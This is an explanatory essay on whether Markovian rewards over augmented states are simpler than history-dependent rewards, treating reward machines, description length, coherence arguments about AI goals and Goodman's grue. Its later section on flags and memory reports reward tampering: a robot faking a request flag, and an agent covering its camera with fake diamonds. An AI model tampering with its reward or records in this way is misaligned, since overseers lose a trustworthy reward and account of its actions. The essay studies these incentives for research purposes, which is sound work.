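# Is a Markovian reward over an augmented state simpler than a history-dependent reward? How the answer depends on state encoding and description language

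## What are the two kinds of reward, and why compare their simplicity?

A reward function assigns numbers to what happens to an agent over time, and the agent does well if their sum is large. Some reward functions depend only on the agent's present situation, while others also depend on the past. For example, a robot might earn a point for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier. A designer can always make the second kind depend only on the present by adding a record of the past to the description of the present. People who infer rewards from behaviour tend to prefer the simpler of two candidates, as do people who argue about what capable artificial agents will want, but here the two candidates may be the same reward written in two ways.

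### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action. Rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

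The restriction makes such problems tractable. Take a policy π, a rule that picks an action in each state, and let V(s) be the discounted reward that an agent following π can expect from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = R(s) + γ · Σₜ Pr(s, π(s), t) · V(t),

where t runs over the possible next states. There is one such equation for each state, and a computer can solve them together. Suppose now that R depended on how the agent had arrived in s. Then V(s) would have no single value, and the standard methods for finding good policies, nearly all of which rest on equations of this form, would have nothing to work on.

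The *base state* describes the situation at one moment, without any added memory. A *history* is the sequence of base states and actions up to the present. A *Markovian reward* is a function of the current state (and action) alone, so whether a reward is Markovian depends on how the state is defined. A *history-dependent reward* differs between at least two histories that end in the same base state and action. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) defines the general case as a function from finite sequences of state–action pairs to real numbers. There are infinitely many such sequences, so no one can write the function out as a table, and every usable history-dependent reward comes in some compressed notation.

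### The coffee robot

The coffee example comes from *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996), which set out the problem of rewarding behaviour that extends over time. The agent earns a reward in states where it has just delivered coffee, provided that an earlier state (perhaps one within the last k steps) contained a request. Without such a request, a delivery earns nothing. If the base state records only the present moment, rewarded and unrewarded deliveries end in the same base state, so the reward depends on history.

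One bit of memory fixes this. The bit m starts at 0, switches to 1 when someone requests coffee, and stays at 1. The reward is 1 for a delivery when m = 1, and 0 otherwise. The table shows two short histories with the same ending.

| Step | History A | m | Reward | History B | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | 1 | 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | nothing | 1 | 0 | nothing | 0 | 0 |
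| 3 | delivery | 1 | 1 | delivery | 0 | 0 |

At step 3 the base states are the same but the rewards differ. The pairs (delivery, 1) and (delivery, 0) are different states, however, and the reward is Markovian over pairs. Brafman and colleagues say this new reward encourages the same behaviour as the old one did on the original states.

Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, point out that a robot without the bit may learn always to make coffee or never to make it, whatever the user asks for, depending on how often requests come and how large the penalty is for making a cup. As an invented example, suppose a request is outstanding on 30% of the occasions when the robot could make coffee, delivering a requested coffee earns a reward of 1, and making any cup incurs a penalty of 0.5. Always making coffee then yields an average of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 per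 occasion, and never making it yields 0. A robot that remembers requests can make coffee only when asked, which yields 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15.

Small changes to the desired behaviour can change how much memory the robot needs. If it must deliver within three steps of a request, one bit is not enough. It needs a counter with four values: one each for a latest request one, two or three steps ago, and one for no request in that window. The same counter works for a graded reward that Bacchus and colleagues describe, which gives r₁ + r₂ + r₃ if the request is fulfilled in one step, r₂ + r₃ if it takes two and r₃ if it takes three.

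### The general construction

The coffee bit is a case of a general recipe. Choose a set of *memory states*, a starting value m₀, and an update rule u. When the agent arrives in base state s′, the memory changes from m to

m′ = u(m, s′).

The pair (s, m) is the *augmented state*, and the reward is a function r(s, m). For the coffee robot, u returns 1 if m was already 1 or if s′ contains a request, and r returns 1 if s contains a delivery and m = 1. If the reward also depends on actions, one can include the last action in the base state, as Gaon and Brafman do.

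A reward machine implements the recipe as a finite automaton. It reads a sequence of labels, which mark the events that matter for the task, and outputs a sequence of rewards. Its internal state is the memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) illustrates this with a mining game on a grid. The agent must find equipment, then find gold or platinum, then reach the market, while avoiding traps throughout. The machine moves from its initial state to an intermediate state when the agent finds equipment, and from there to one state for platinum or another for gold. When the agent reaches the market, the machine moves to a terminal state and gives a reward of 1.1 for platinum or 1 for gold. A trap also ends the game, with no reward. The five internal states record everything about the past that the reward requires and omit other details,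 such as the agent's route across the grid.

Combining the original process with the machine gives an ordinary Markov decision process, called the *product*, whose states are all pairs of a base state and an internal state. The agent moves from (s, v) to (s′, v′) with the original probability of going from s to s′ if the machine goes from v to v′ on the label of that move, and with probability zero otherwise. With 40 grid cells and five internal states, the product has at most 200 states. The reward is Markovian there, and Corazza and colleagues note that learning with the machine amounts to running Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the product.

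The same reward can require different amounts of memory depending on whether it is computed from the memory before or after the update. Suppose that each request earns a reward for one delivery only, so the memory must reset after service. A reward machine assigns the reward during the transition, using the old internal state and the new label, so it needs only two internal states, waiting and not waiting. In the recipe above, the reward depends on the base state and the memory *after* the update. Two values are then too few, because the memory is 0 after both requested and unrequested deliveries. It needs a third value, "just served", to distinguish them.

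In the extreme case, the memory is the whole history. The update rule appends the latest base state to the list, and r can be any function of the list. Every history-dependent reward therefore has a Markovian form, but the number of augmented states grows exponentially with the length of the history. The coffee robot has four base states if requests and deliveries can each be present or absent, so with one memory bit it has eight augmented states. With full histories as memory, the tenth step alone has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 augmented states, and the agent never visits any of them twice. Gaon and Brafman remark that adding information to the state can make a reward Markovian "except for pathological cases". Presumably they mean adding memory of a manageable, finite size. That would not be enough for a reward for having made exactly as many deliveries as there have been requests, over an unlimited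 time, because it needs a counter without an upper limit.

Bacchus and colleagues call an augmented process an *expansion* if it faithfully represents the original. Each expanded state corresponds to exactly one base state, and each base state has one expanded version that serves as its starting point, with an empty past. The dynamics must match, so if an action leads from s to s′ with some positive probability, then from any expanded version of s it leads with the same probability to exactly one expanded version of s′. The rewards must also match, so along any feasible sequence of base states, the history-dependent reward equals the Markovian reward of the expanded state that the process has reached. An optimal policy for the expansion then gives an optimal policy for the original problem.

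The definition doesn't limit the size of an expansion, so the one-bit version of the coffee problem and the version that stores everything both qualify. Computer scientists care about the difference because solving a Markov decision process takes more computation as the number of states grows. For Brafman and colleagues, the main question is how to enrich the state as little as possible. In this sense, a Markovian form is simple if it needs few memory states. People who reason about unknown agents usually mean instead that it takes few bits to describe.

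### Counting bits

A *description language* is a rule that assigns bit strings to rewards. The *description length* L(R) of a reward R is the number of bits in the shortest string that describes it in that language. Before any behaviour is observed, a *simplicity prior* gives R a probability proportional to 2^(−L(R)), so each additional bit halves the probability. If no string in the language is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−L(R)) add up to at most one, so they can serve as probabilities.

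Short rewards are easy to find, but some, such as a constant reward, explain nothing. An observer who wants to explain behaviour therefore also measures how well a reward predicts it. A *two-part code* for a behaviour B uses L(R) bits to describe a reward R, then L(B | R) bits to describe the behaviour given that reward. The second part equals −log₂ P(B | R), where P(B | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would behave that way. By Bayes' rule, the reward with the shortest total code length is also the most probable one after the observation.

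An observer watches the coffee robot for 20 mornings. Each morning starts afresh, with or without a request, and an hour later the robot chooses whether to bring a cup. It brings one on every morning with a request and on no others. The observer knows about the requests and has to explain only the robot's 20 choices. We assume that the robot always chooses the option with the higher reward and tosses a coin when the rewards are equal. We also assume that a constant reward takes 2 bits to describe, that "give 1 for a delivery after a request, and subtract 0.5 for every cup" takes 12 bits, and that a reward for one particular sequence of choices takes 5 bits plus one for each choice.

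| Candidate reward | Bits for the reward | Bits for the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Delivery after a request, less the charge for cups | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Exactly these 20 choices | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Under the constant reward the robot is indifferent, so each choice is a coin toss and takes one bit to encode. Under the request-based reward the robot is never indifferent, because a cup earns a net 0.5 on a morning with a request and loses 0.5 on any other morning, so the reward predicts all 20 choices. Without the charge, the robot would be indifferent on mornings with no request, and each of those choices would take a bit to encode. The custom-made reward also predicts all 20 choices, but only because its description contains them. The request-based reward's total is 10 bits shorter than the constant reward's, which is odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favor, and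 13 bits shorter than the custom-made reward's, or 8,192 to 1. After 200 mornings its total would still be 12 bits, while the other two would be above 200. The figures of 2, 12 and 5 are stipulated, and another language would give different ones.

### Why the simpler reward matters

The custom-made reward in the last row is central to a dispute about artificial agents. Theorems in decision theory, the best known by von Neumann and Morgenstern, show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. In this dispute, a utility function scores an outcome, which may be an entire history. The sum of rewards over all steps is one such score. Some writers on AI risk have used these theorems, in what are often called coherence arguments, to support the expectation that advanced AI systems will pursue goals.

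The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorems exclude no behaviour. Grace (2021) illustrates the point with a creature that only twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that returns 1 for doing whatever it in fact does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that an agent could always have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other.

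The construction takes some care when the utility is a sum of rewards. A reward of 1 for each action that a given policy prescribes may not make that policy optimal. Suppose the policy walks the robot into a shutdown at step 5 of a possible 100. A robot that obeys earns 5, but one that disobeys only at step 5 has 4 by then and can collect 95 more by obeying for the rest of the run. Giving no reward from the first departure onwards fixes this, because the disobedient robot then earns only 4. It also makes the reward history-dependent, with one bit of memory for whether the agent has ever departed from the policy (and more if the policy itself depends on the past).

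So "this agent maximises a utility function over histories" is compatible with anything the agent might do. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts the argument as technically sound but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. A common reply in the online debate is that, although utility theory rules out no policy, a prior that favours simple utility functions together with simple beliefs yields different predictions from a prior that favours simple policies. The claim that capable agents maximise utility then predicts that a *simple* utility function will tend to explain their behaviour. On this reading, the twitching creature is not a counterexample, because its utility function has to specify the twitches. The defender of utility theory who made this case did not claim to derive it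 from the coherence theorems, and was unsure whether anyone could modify them to include a simplicity assumption.

A rival reply, which needs no bit counting, is that grading later outcomes during training will penalise strategies that go round in circles, so peculiar preferences over histories will not survive. This reply relies on the fact that training grades outcomes. Critics of the coherence arguments can accept that fact, because their complaint was that the theorems alone do not establish it.

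The simplicity reply assumes a description language, in which utility functions have lengths, and a choice of what those functions take as inputs. If the inputs are whole histories, "1 if the robot turns left at step 7, otherwise 0" is a very short utility function, and there are many like it. A prior that favours short descriptions does not by itself favour anything people would recognise as a goal. If the inputs are only the consequences of actions, ordinary rules of conduct such as "never lie" become long and awkward to describe, although plenty of people seem to live by them.

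An agent that acts at random can run a short program that tosses a coin at each step. But a utility function that ranks its actual run of n tosses above all others needs roughly n bits, so by this measure a very simple agent has a very complicated goal. One participant in the debate proposed adding notes to the description of the world, such as "a random process generated this action". The utility function then only has to count notes, and it is as short as the program. The reply was that one would need a note for every kind of process an agent might run, and might as well describe the processes directly.

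The coffee robot's memory bit is this kind of note. If the bit is already in the state, the reward can be described as "reward a delivery when the bit is 1", without mentioning the past. If the description must also include the rule for updating the bit, it has to specify again what counts as an earlier request. The definition of a simplicity prior doesn't specify which of these description lengths to use, or whether the Markovian and history-dependent forms should have separate probabilities.

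## Are these two hypotheses, or two descriptions of one reward?

An observer can describe the coffee robot's reward as a rule about past requests or as a rule about a memory bit. Asking which is simpler could mean three things, and only the last two involve a disagreement about the robot. The observer may be choosing how to write down one reward function. Or the observer may be asking whether the reward depends on the base state alone or also on the past. Or the memory bit may be a physical object, such as a flag on the kitchen counter, and the observer may be asking whether the robot is rewarded for responding to the flag or to the request.

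### One reward in two notations

Let R be a reward function on histories, and let an update rule u with starting value m₀ and a reward function r form an augmentation that gives the same reward as R on every possible history. Let K(x) be the description length of x in a universal language, which can simulate any other language by adding a fixed prefix to that language's programs. Then K(R) is the length of the shortest program that takes a history and returns its reward, and K(u, r) is the length of the shortest program that specifies both u (including m₀) and r.

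To turn a program for u and r into a program for R, one adds a loop. The loop starts the memory at m₀, applies u to each base state of the history in turn, and applies r at the end. It is the same loop for every reward, so it adds a fixed number of bits c₁:

K(R) ≤ K(u, r) + c₁.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the general version for strings: K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f), up to a constant. Applying a computable function f to x adds at most the information needed to describe f.

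For the other direction, let the memory be the whole history, so that r is R itself. The update rule only appends the latest base state, which takes a fixed number of bits c₂, so the shortest of all the augmentations that match R satisfies

min K(u, r) ≤ K(R) + c₂.

The two lengths therefore differ by at most the larger of c₁ and c₂, whatever the reward is. How large such constants can be depends on the language.

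The inequalities count the bits for u, and leaving them out can make the Markovian form look much shorter than it is. Suppose the robot earns its point only if someone has first recited a password of 10,000 random bits. If m = 1 means that someone has given the password, r is still the short rule that rewards a delivery when m = 1, but u now has to contain the password. For nearly all such passwords, K(u, r) and K(R) are both around 10,000 bits or more.

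A memory that stores everything is hardly what an engineer means by augmenting the state, so it is worth checking that the result survives with a small memory. Suppose that there are finitely many base states, and that some machine with finitely many memory states computes R. It is easiest to follow the convention of reward machines, where the reward at each step depends on the old memory and the new base state. Two histories then need different memory states exactly when some continuation would earn different rewards after one than after the other. Let n be the number of memory states that this requires. A program that has R and n can build the smallest machine as follows:

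1. List all histories of up to n steps, including the empty one.
2. Extend each history by every continuation of up to n steps, and use R to compute the rewards along the way.
3. Put two histories in the same group if every continuation earns the same rewards after both. The groups are the memory states.
4. To find where a base state s leads from a group, take one of the group's histories with fewer than n steps, append s, and look up the group of the result.

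For the coffee robot, n = 2. A delivery without a new request earns 1 after any history that contains a request and 0 after any other, so the histories fall into two groups and the procedure recovers the memory bit. In general, n steps are enough because every memory state is reachable in fewer than n steps, and any two memory states give different rewards on some continuation of fewer than n steps. Without n, the program would have no stopping rule, since some much longer history might require another memory state.

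Stating n takes at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits plus a constant, by another bound in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. So

K(smallest machine) ≤ K(R) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c₃.

The two logarithmic terms come to 4 bits for the four-valued counter and about 29 bits for a machine with a million memory states. The procedure works equally well with an upper bound on n, and a round bound such as 2²⁰ may take fewer bits to state. Running the procedure for a million memory states would be infeasible, but description length doesn't depend on running time.

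The two forms still differ in length by a few bits, and a simplicity prior turns that difference into odds. Whether it should do so here depends on what the prior assigns probabilities to. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which infers tasks from demonstrations, distinguishes a *concept* from a *representation*. A concept is the set of complete paths that count as performing the task. A representation is a written object, such as an automaton, that picks out a concept and has an unambiguous encoding in bits. The paper notes that this distinction is valuable when assigning prior probabilities, and it uses a simplicity prior on representations. Here the reward function corresponds to the concept, and its history-dependent and Markovian forms are two representations of it.

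A prior on reward functions gives R a single probability, perhaps proportional to 2^(−K(R)), however many ways there are to write R. A prior on representations gives the history-dependent and Markovian forms separate probabilities, which depend on the description language. If the history-dependent form takes 12 bits in some language and the Markovian form takes 15, the prior odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the history-dependent form. The odds stay at 8 to 1 whether the observer watches the robot for 20 mornings or 20,000, because both forms assign the same probability to everything the robot does.

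Predictions about the robot depend on the total weight of all the ways to write its reward. Here the total is 2^(−12) + 2^(−15), which is nine-eighths of the shorter form's weight, a gain of about 0.17 bits. The gain can be larger in languages that allow many spellings of the same reward. If an automaton's internal states can appear in any order after the initial one, the five-state machine for the mining game has 4! = 24 spellings of equal length. Together they have 24 times the weight of a single spelling, a gain of 4.6 bits, and this gain grows with the number of memory states.

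### A claim about the base state

Once the base state is fixed, the claim that the reward depends only on the current base state can be false. With four base states and rewards of 0 or 1 (ignoring actions), there are 2⁴ = 16 Markovian reward functions. The first three steps allow 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 histories, so there are 2⁸⁴ reward functions over those histories, and all but 16 are history-dependent.

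The 20 mornings with the coffee robot test this claim. When the robot decides whether to bring a cup, the base state is the same every morning, because the request came an hour earlier. Under a Markovian reward over base states, it would always bring a cup, never bring one, or be indifferent. It brought cups on some mornings and not on others, which leaves only indifference, and the constant reward lost to the request-based one by 22 bits to 12. Simplicity can change the result of this comparison. After only five mornings, some with requests and some without, the constant reward would have been ahead by 7 bits to 12, and the two would have tied after ten.

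Some tasks can't be captured by any Markovian reward over the given base states. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should go all the way around a grid, in either direction. A reward captures this task only if the clockwise and counterclockwise policies both score higher than all others. But if both are optimal, then both directions are optimal moves in every cell on the loop, because each policy passes through every cell. A policy that goes clockwise in one cell and counterclockwise in the next must then be optimal too, even though it only moves back and forth between two cells. Whether a move is good depends on which way the robot was already going. If the last move is added to the base state, a point for repeating that move is a Markovian reward, and on a simple ring of cells it singles out the two desired policies.

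Such tasks are common. In an extended abstract of the same work, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) describe sampling 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markovian rewards could express only some of the sets. But these results concern singling out several policies at once, and an observer usually sees an agent follow just one. A robot that only ever goes clockwise is compatible with a Markovian reward over positions that gives a point for each clockwise move.

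### A reward that depends on the flag

In the general construction the memory is always correct because u computes it from the history, but a flag on the counter might not be. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies this sort of external memory, as when a reader folds the corner of a page instead of remembering where she stopped. It defines an *artifact* as an observation that makes it certain that another observation came earlier. The paper proves that one can shorten any history containing an artifact by at least one observation without losing information about the next observation. That certainty is a property of the environment, though, and for each environment with artifacts the paper constructs a copy in which noise destroys it.

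Suppose a flag goes up at the first request of the morning and stays up until the robot has made its choice. As long as nobody touches the flag, "reward a delivery after a request" and "reward a delivery when the flag is up" give the same rewards. If someone lowers it before the robot chooses, the request has still happened, but the flag is down. The table gives the net reward for bringing a cup, after the usual charge of 0.5.

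| Request that morning | Flag at the time of choice | Net reward if it depends on the request | Net reward if it depends on the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| yes | down (someone lowered it) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| no | down | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| no | up (someone raised it) | −0.5 | 0.5 |

These are two different reward functions. If the flag is part of the base state, the reward based on the flag is Markovian and the one based on the request is not. So the dispute has the same form as the one about going around the grid, except that here the two rewards agree until someone interferes.

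The test works only if the robot knows what happened. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, ran a similar intervention on two robot control policies. The robot picks up a block from a tray and later has to return it to the same tray, when nothing in view shows which tray that was. They replaced the robot's stored history with one from a run with the opposite target and left its current input alone. In all 48 continuations for each policy, the robot went for the target in the substituted history and never completed its own task. When they reinstalled the robot's own history, it succeeded in 48 of 48 cases with one policy and 47 of 48 with the other. The robot's behaviour followed the record, but a robot rewarded for acting on the true past would have done the same, because the record was its only evidence of that past.

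The comparison is more revealing if the robot can alter the record itself. As before, requests come on 30% of occasions, but now the robot can raise the flag, which reduces its reward by 0.1. If the reward depends on the flag, the robot should raise it whenever there has been no request and then bring coffee, for a net reward of 0.4. Its average reward rises from 0.15 to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43. If the reward depends on the request, the robot gains nothing by raising the flag. It might even give up some reward to protect the flag. If the flag is its only source of information about requests, keeping it accurate is worth up to 0.15 per occasion, because without that information the robot can do no better than never making coffee.

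Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse incentives of this kind. In one of their grid worlds, the agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. It does best by covering its whole view with fakes and then visiting the goal area. One remedy they consider is to base the reward on the full history of actions and observations, which includes the agent's trips to collect the fakes. Another, from Bill Hibbard, is to base it on the agent's *belief state*, the internal summary of the past that the agent uses for prediction.

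Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state contains no more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. R was built from u and r in the same way. But changing how the history is summarised affects only the belief-based reward. In their example, one predictive model writes 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another writes it as (0.1, 0.9). If the second model replaces the first and the reward remains the same function of these numbers, the reward will encourage the opposite behaviour, although the environment hasn't changed. The coffee robot would have the same problem if a software update swapped the meanings of 0 and 1 in its memory. Someone who uses the bit only as notation would change r to match, so the reward for each history would stay the same.

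Storing the entire history doesn't remove the problem, because an agent has to store it somewhere. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* considers agents whose goals are defined over whole histories but whose memory is part of the environment, so the environment can rewrite it. Such an agent evaluates its actions by the history in its memory, even if that history is false. It can sometimes prove that the record is counterfeit, for example if the record contains an action that its own policy would never have chosen. But an environment can also repeatedly let the record grow, cut off half of the new part, and change the last remaining observation. The record then looks genuine at every step, while the number of forgotten steps keeps growing. So when a machine computes a history-dependent reward from its own files, the reward is, strictly speaking, a function of those files,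 which may not match the actual history.

Designers can also make the reward depend on what really happened and treat the memory as an estimate. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with reward machines when the event detectors make mistakes. In one example, a detector for coffee machines is right 99% of the time, whether or not one is present. But only two of the 108 grid cells contain a coffee machine, so when the detector fires, there is only about a 65% chance that the agent has reached one. The agent therefore keeps a probability for each internal state of the reward machine. The paper assumes that the environment still judges success correctly, as a human supervisor might, so a false detection can mislead the agent without triggering the reward.

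Until someone interferes with the flag or the robot gets a chance to, an observer can use only simplicity to choose between the request version of the reward and the flag version. If the flag is already in the base state, only the request version has to include the update rule, which may add only a few bits if it can refer back to the description of how the flag works. If the flag version takes 9 bits and the request version takes 12, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the flag. But if the robot watches someone lower the flag and still brings the requested coffee, that rules out the flag version, assuming the robot always chooses the higher reward. The 9-bit length is plausible only if the language has a short name for the flag. If the memory is one bit among a billion in the robot's computer, specifying its address takes about 30 bits, and the request version may well be shorter.

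## Can re-encoding the state reverse which reward is simpler?

The flag version of the coffee robot's reward was short because the state already contained a flag. If an observer describes the same situation with other variables, a different reward may be short. For a two-position switch, a change of variables exactly reverses which of two rewards is shorter.

### One switch, two encodings

At each step, a robot either flips a switch or leaves it alone. Let s be the resulting position, 0 for off or 1 for on, with s = 0 at the start. Let d be 1 if the position has just changed and 0 if it hasn't. Reward A gives a point when s = 1, and reward B gives a point when d = 1. Here is one run of six steps.

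| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position s (and payment under A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change d (and payment under B) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The run earns 4 points under A and 3 under B. The robot earns the most under A by flipping the switch once and then leaving it on, and the most under B by flipping it at every step.

Suppose one observer records only the switch's position. A is then Markovian, and B needs one bit of memory for the previous position. Another observer records only whether the switch has just changed. For this observer, B is Markovian, and A needs one bit for the parity of all past changes, because the switch is on exactly when it has changed an odd number of times.

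Both observers write their rewards as reward machines that read a 0 or a 1 at each step. For each internal state and symbol, the machine's table gives the next internal state and the payment. With one internal state there is no next state to specify, so the table has two entries of one bit each, or 2 bits. With two internal states it has four entries of two bits each, or 8 bits. (Stating the number of internal states would take a few more bits, but the same number in both encodings.) These are the two longer tables, for machines that start in internal state 0:

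| Internal state | Symbol | B, reading positions | A, reading changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | go to 0, pay 0 | go to 0, pay 0 |
| 0 | 1 | go to 1, pay 1 | go to 1, pay 1 |
| 1 | 0 | go to 0, pay 1 | go to 1, pay 1 |
| 1 | 1 | go to 1, pay 0 | go to 0, pay 0 |

So the observer of positions needs 2 bits to describe A and 8 to describe B, while the observer of changes needs 8 for A and 2 for B. A simplicity prior turns this 6-bit difference into odds of 64 to 1, in favour of A for the first observer and B for the second.

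Suppose that A and B are the only candidates, that the robot always chooses the higher reward, and that it flips the switch at the first step. Flipping it earns the higher reward under both A and B, so the odds don't change. The observer of positions is then about 98% sure that the robot will leave the switch on, and the observer of changes is about 98% sure that it will flip the switch back. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) remark in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that from a purely practical point of view, only predictions matter, not the models behind them. The observers' disagreement matters even by that standard, because they predict different actions.

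The robot's second move settles this dispute, but a less reliable robot would take longer to settle it. Suppose the robot makes the better choice only two times out of three. Whenever it finds the switch on, flipping it doubles the odds of B and leaving it doubles the odds of A. When the switch is off, flipping is the better choice under both rewards, so the robot's choice is uninformative. If the robot finds the switch on six times and flips it each time, the observer of positions will then give A and B even odds, while the observer of changes will favour B by 4,096 to 1. Their odds will always differ by that factor, although enough evidence will eventually make both nearly certain of the same reward.

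### Which recodings are possible?

Neither observer lacks information. Write ⊕ for addition without carrying, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, and let t number the steps. Then

dₜ = sₜ ⊕ sₜ₋₁ and sₜ = d₁ ⊕ d₂ ⊕ … ⊕ dₜ.

Each observer can work out the other's records up to the present from their own, without using later steps. This matters because a reward machine might be unable to output today's reward if the state could include whether the switch will be on tomorrow.

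The formulas translate whole histories, not single readings. A reading of d = 0 is compatible with either position, and a reading of s = 1 doesn't show whether the switch has just changed. Renaming the two positions couldn't produce the reversal, because a function of the state remains one under new names.

The same method works for any reward R that, after any history, gives a point for exactly one of the two possible next positions. At each step, record e = 1 if R gives a point and e = 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows the earlier positions can infer the new one from e, so the recoding is invertible, and R becomes the 2-bit reward "give a point when e = 1". Over three steps, the robot can face seven situations before a move: one at the start, two after one step and four after two. R can give the point for either next position in each situation, so there are 2⁷ = 128 such rewards. In R's own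 encoding, only R and its opposite are Markovian, and the other 126 depend on history. So for any two of the 128 that aren't opposites, an observer can choose an encoding that makes either one simpler than the other.

Some rewards cannot be made Markovian by any step-by-step invertible recoding into two symbols. One example is a reward given only when the switch has been on for two steps in a row. The number of next positions that earn this reward is zero when the switch is off and one when it is on. Any such recoding preserves that number after each history, but a Markovian reward would require it to be constant, because the same symbols are rewarded at every step.

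Re-encoding the state with only four symbols also cannot make the coffee robot's reward Markovian, because the number of base states that earn a point changes after a request. Before any request, only one of the four would earn a point, the one with a request and a delivery at the same moment. After a request, both states with a delivery would. The memory bit supplies the extra symbols that a Markovian version needs.

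### How far back must an observer look?

Table length is one of several measures of complexity. Another is the number of earlier readings an observer needs to work out the current reward.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading positions | 0 | 1 |
| Reading changes | all of them | 0 |

The ranking still reverses, but the gap between the rewards is now larger under one encoding than the other. B never needs more than one earlier reading. For the observer of changes, A needs the entire past, because a run of zeros of any length is compatible with the switch being on or off. The tables don't show this difference because parity and the previous position each take one bit to store, although some logics used to write rewards can't express parity at all. If the two encodings are weighted equally, A and B tie at an average of 5 bits, but B needs fewer earlier readings on average.

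The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* describes a similar measure for scientific theories, an early proposal by Elliott Sober. On this measure, a theory is simpler if it needs less extra information to answer a given question. For finding y, y = 4x is simpler than y = 2z + 2x because it requires only x. To determine whether the present step is rewarded, A requires one position reading and B requires two. If the readings are changes in position instead, B requires one and A requires all of them.

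Needing the whole past has practical drawbacks. If observers arrive late, one who sees positions can apply B from the second reading onwards, but one who sees only changes and doesn't know the position can never apply A. Misreading one position makes at most two of B's rewards wrong, whereas missing one change makes every later reward from A wrong until another mistake occurs. An engineer could reasonably choose to record positions for this reason, but that isn't evidence that a robot with a reliable record is pursuing A.

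### Goodman's grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about induction. An object is *grue* if it is first observed before some future time t and is green, or first observed after t and is blue. It is *bleen* if the colours are the other way round. If every emerald seen so far is green, then every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well and are equally short, but they make different predictions about emeralds first observed after t.

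A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not make it more contrived than "green". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who judges simplicity by the wording of a hypothesis can therefore reverse the judgment by switching languages. Similarly, y = x is straight and y = x³ is curved on ordinary axes, but plotting the cube root of y instead makes y = x³ straight and y = x curved. The encyclopedia claims more generally that for any two different functions, some choice of scales makes either one straight and the other curved. It also cites Priest's *Gruesome Simplicity* (1976) among works that question whether judgments of simplicity have any principled basis.

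The switch has the same structure. We can describe it in terms of positions or changes. Each vocabulary can define the other, and each makes a different hypothesis short. In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober separates the question of whether past green emeralds support one generalisation about grue over the other from the question of whether they support one prediction about the next emerald over the other. Both questions arise for the switch, because after the robot's first flip the two observers have the same evidence but favour different rewards and expect different second moves.

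However, the two translations between positions and changes differ, since one uses only the previous step and the other uses the whole past. The translation between green and grue is the same in both directions, and a switch can have this symmetry too. Let e equal s for the first three steps and 1 − s from then on, and let E be the reward given when e = 1. Applying the rule twice gives back s. To compute E from s, a machine must count three steps, which takes four internal states and a table of 8 × 3 = 24 bits. Computing A from e takes the same table. In either case, an observer must look back three steps to check whether three earlier readings exist. No measure based only on the form of the rule can rank one reward as simpler than the other.

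Steady behaviour under A doesn't show that A is the simpler goal either, because which behaviour counts as steady depends on the encoding. The best four-step run under A is 1, 1, 1, 1 in positions and 1, 0, 0, 0 in changes, while the best run under B is 1, 0, 1, 0 in positions and 1, 1, 1, 1 in changes. Gemes, in *The World in Itself*, uses grue in the same way to argue against the usual understanding of the claim that nature is uniform.

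*Not Enough There There* generalises Goodman's problem. When the evidence doesn't logically settle which hypothesis is true, any procedure for detecting which one the evidence favours has to treat some properties as special beforehand. Replies to the grue problem can be read as proposals about which properties to treat this way.

### Do the replies to grue work for states?

The LessWrong post *green emeralds grue diamonds* notes that we can't solve the problem by dismissing "grue" as an either-or concept, unlike "green", though people are tempted to. For the switch, we can't dismiss d as a derived variable either. Its definition in terms of s mentions an earlier position, but the definition of s in terms of d mentions every earlier change.

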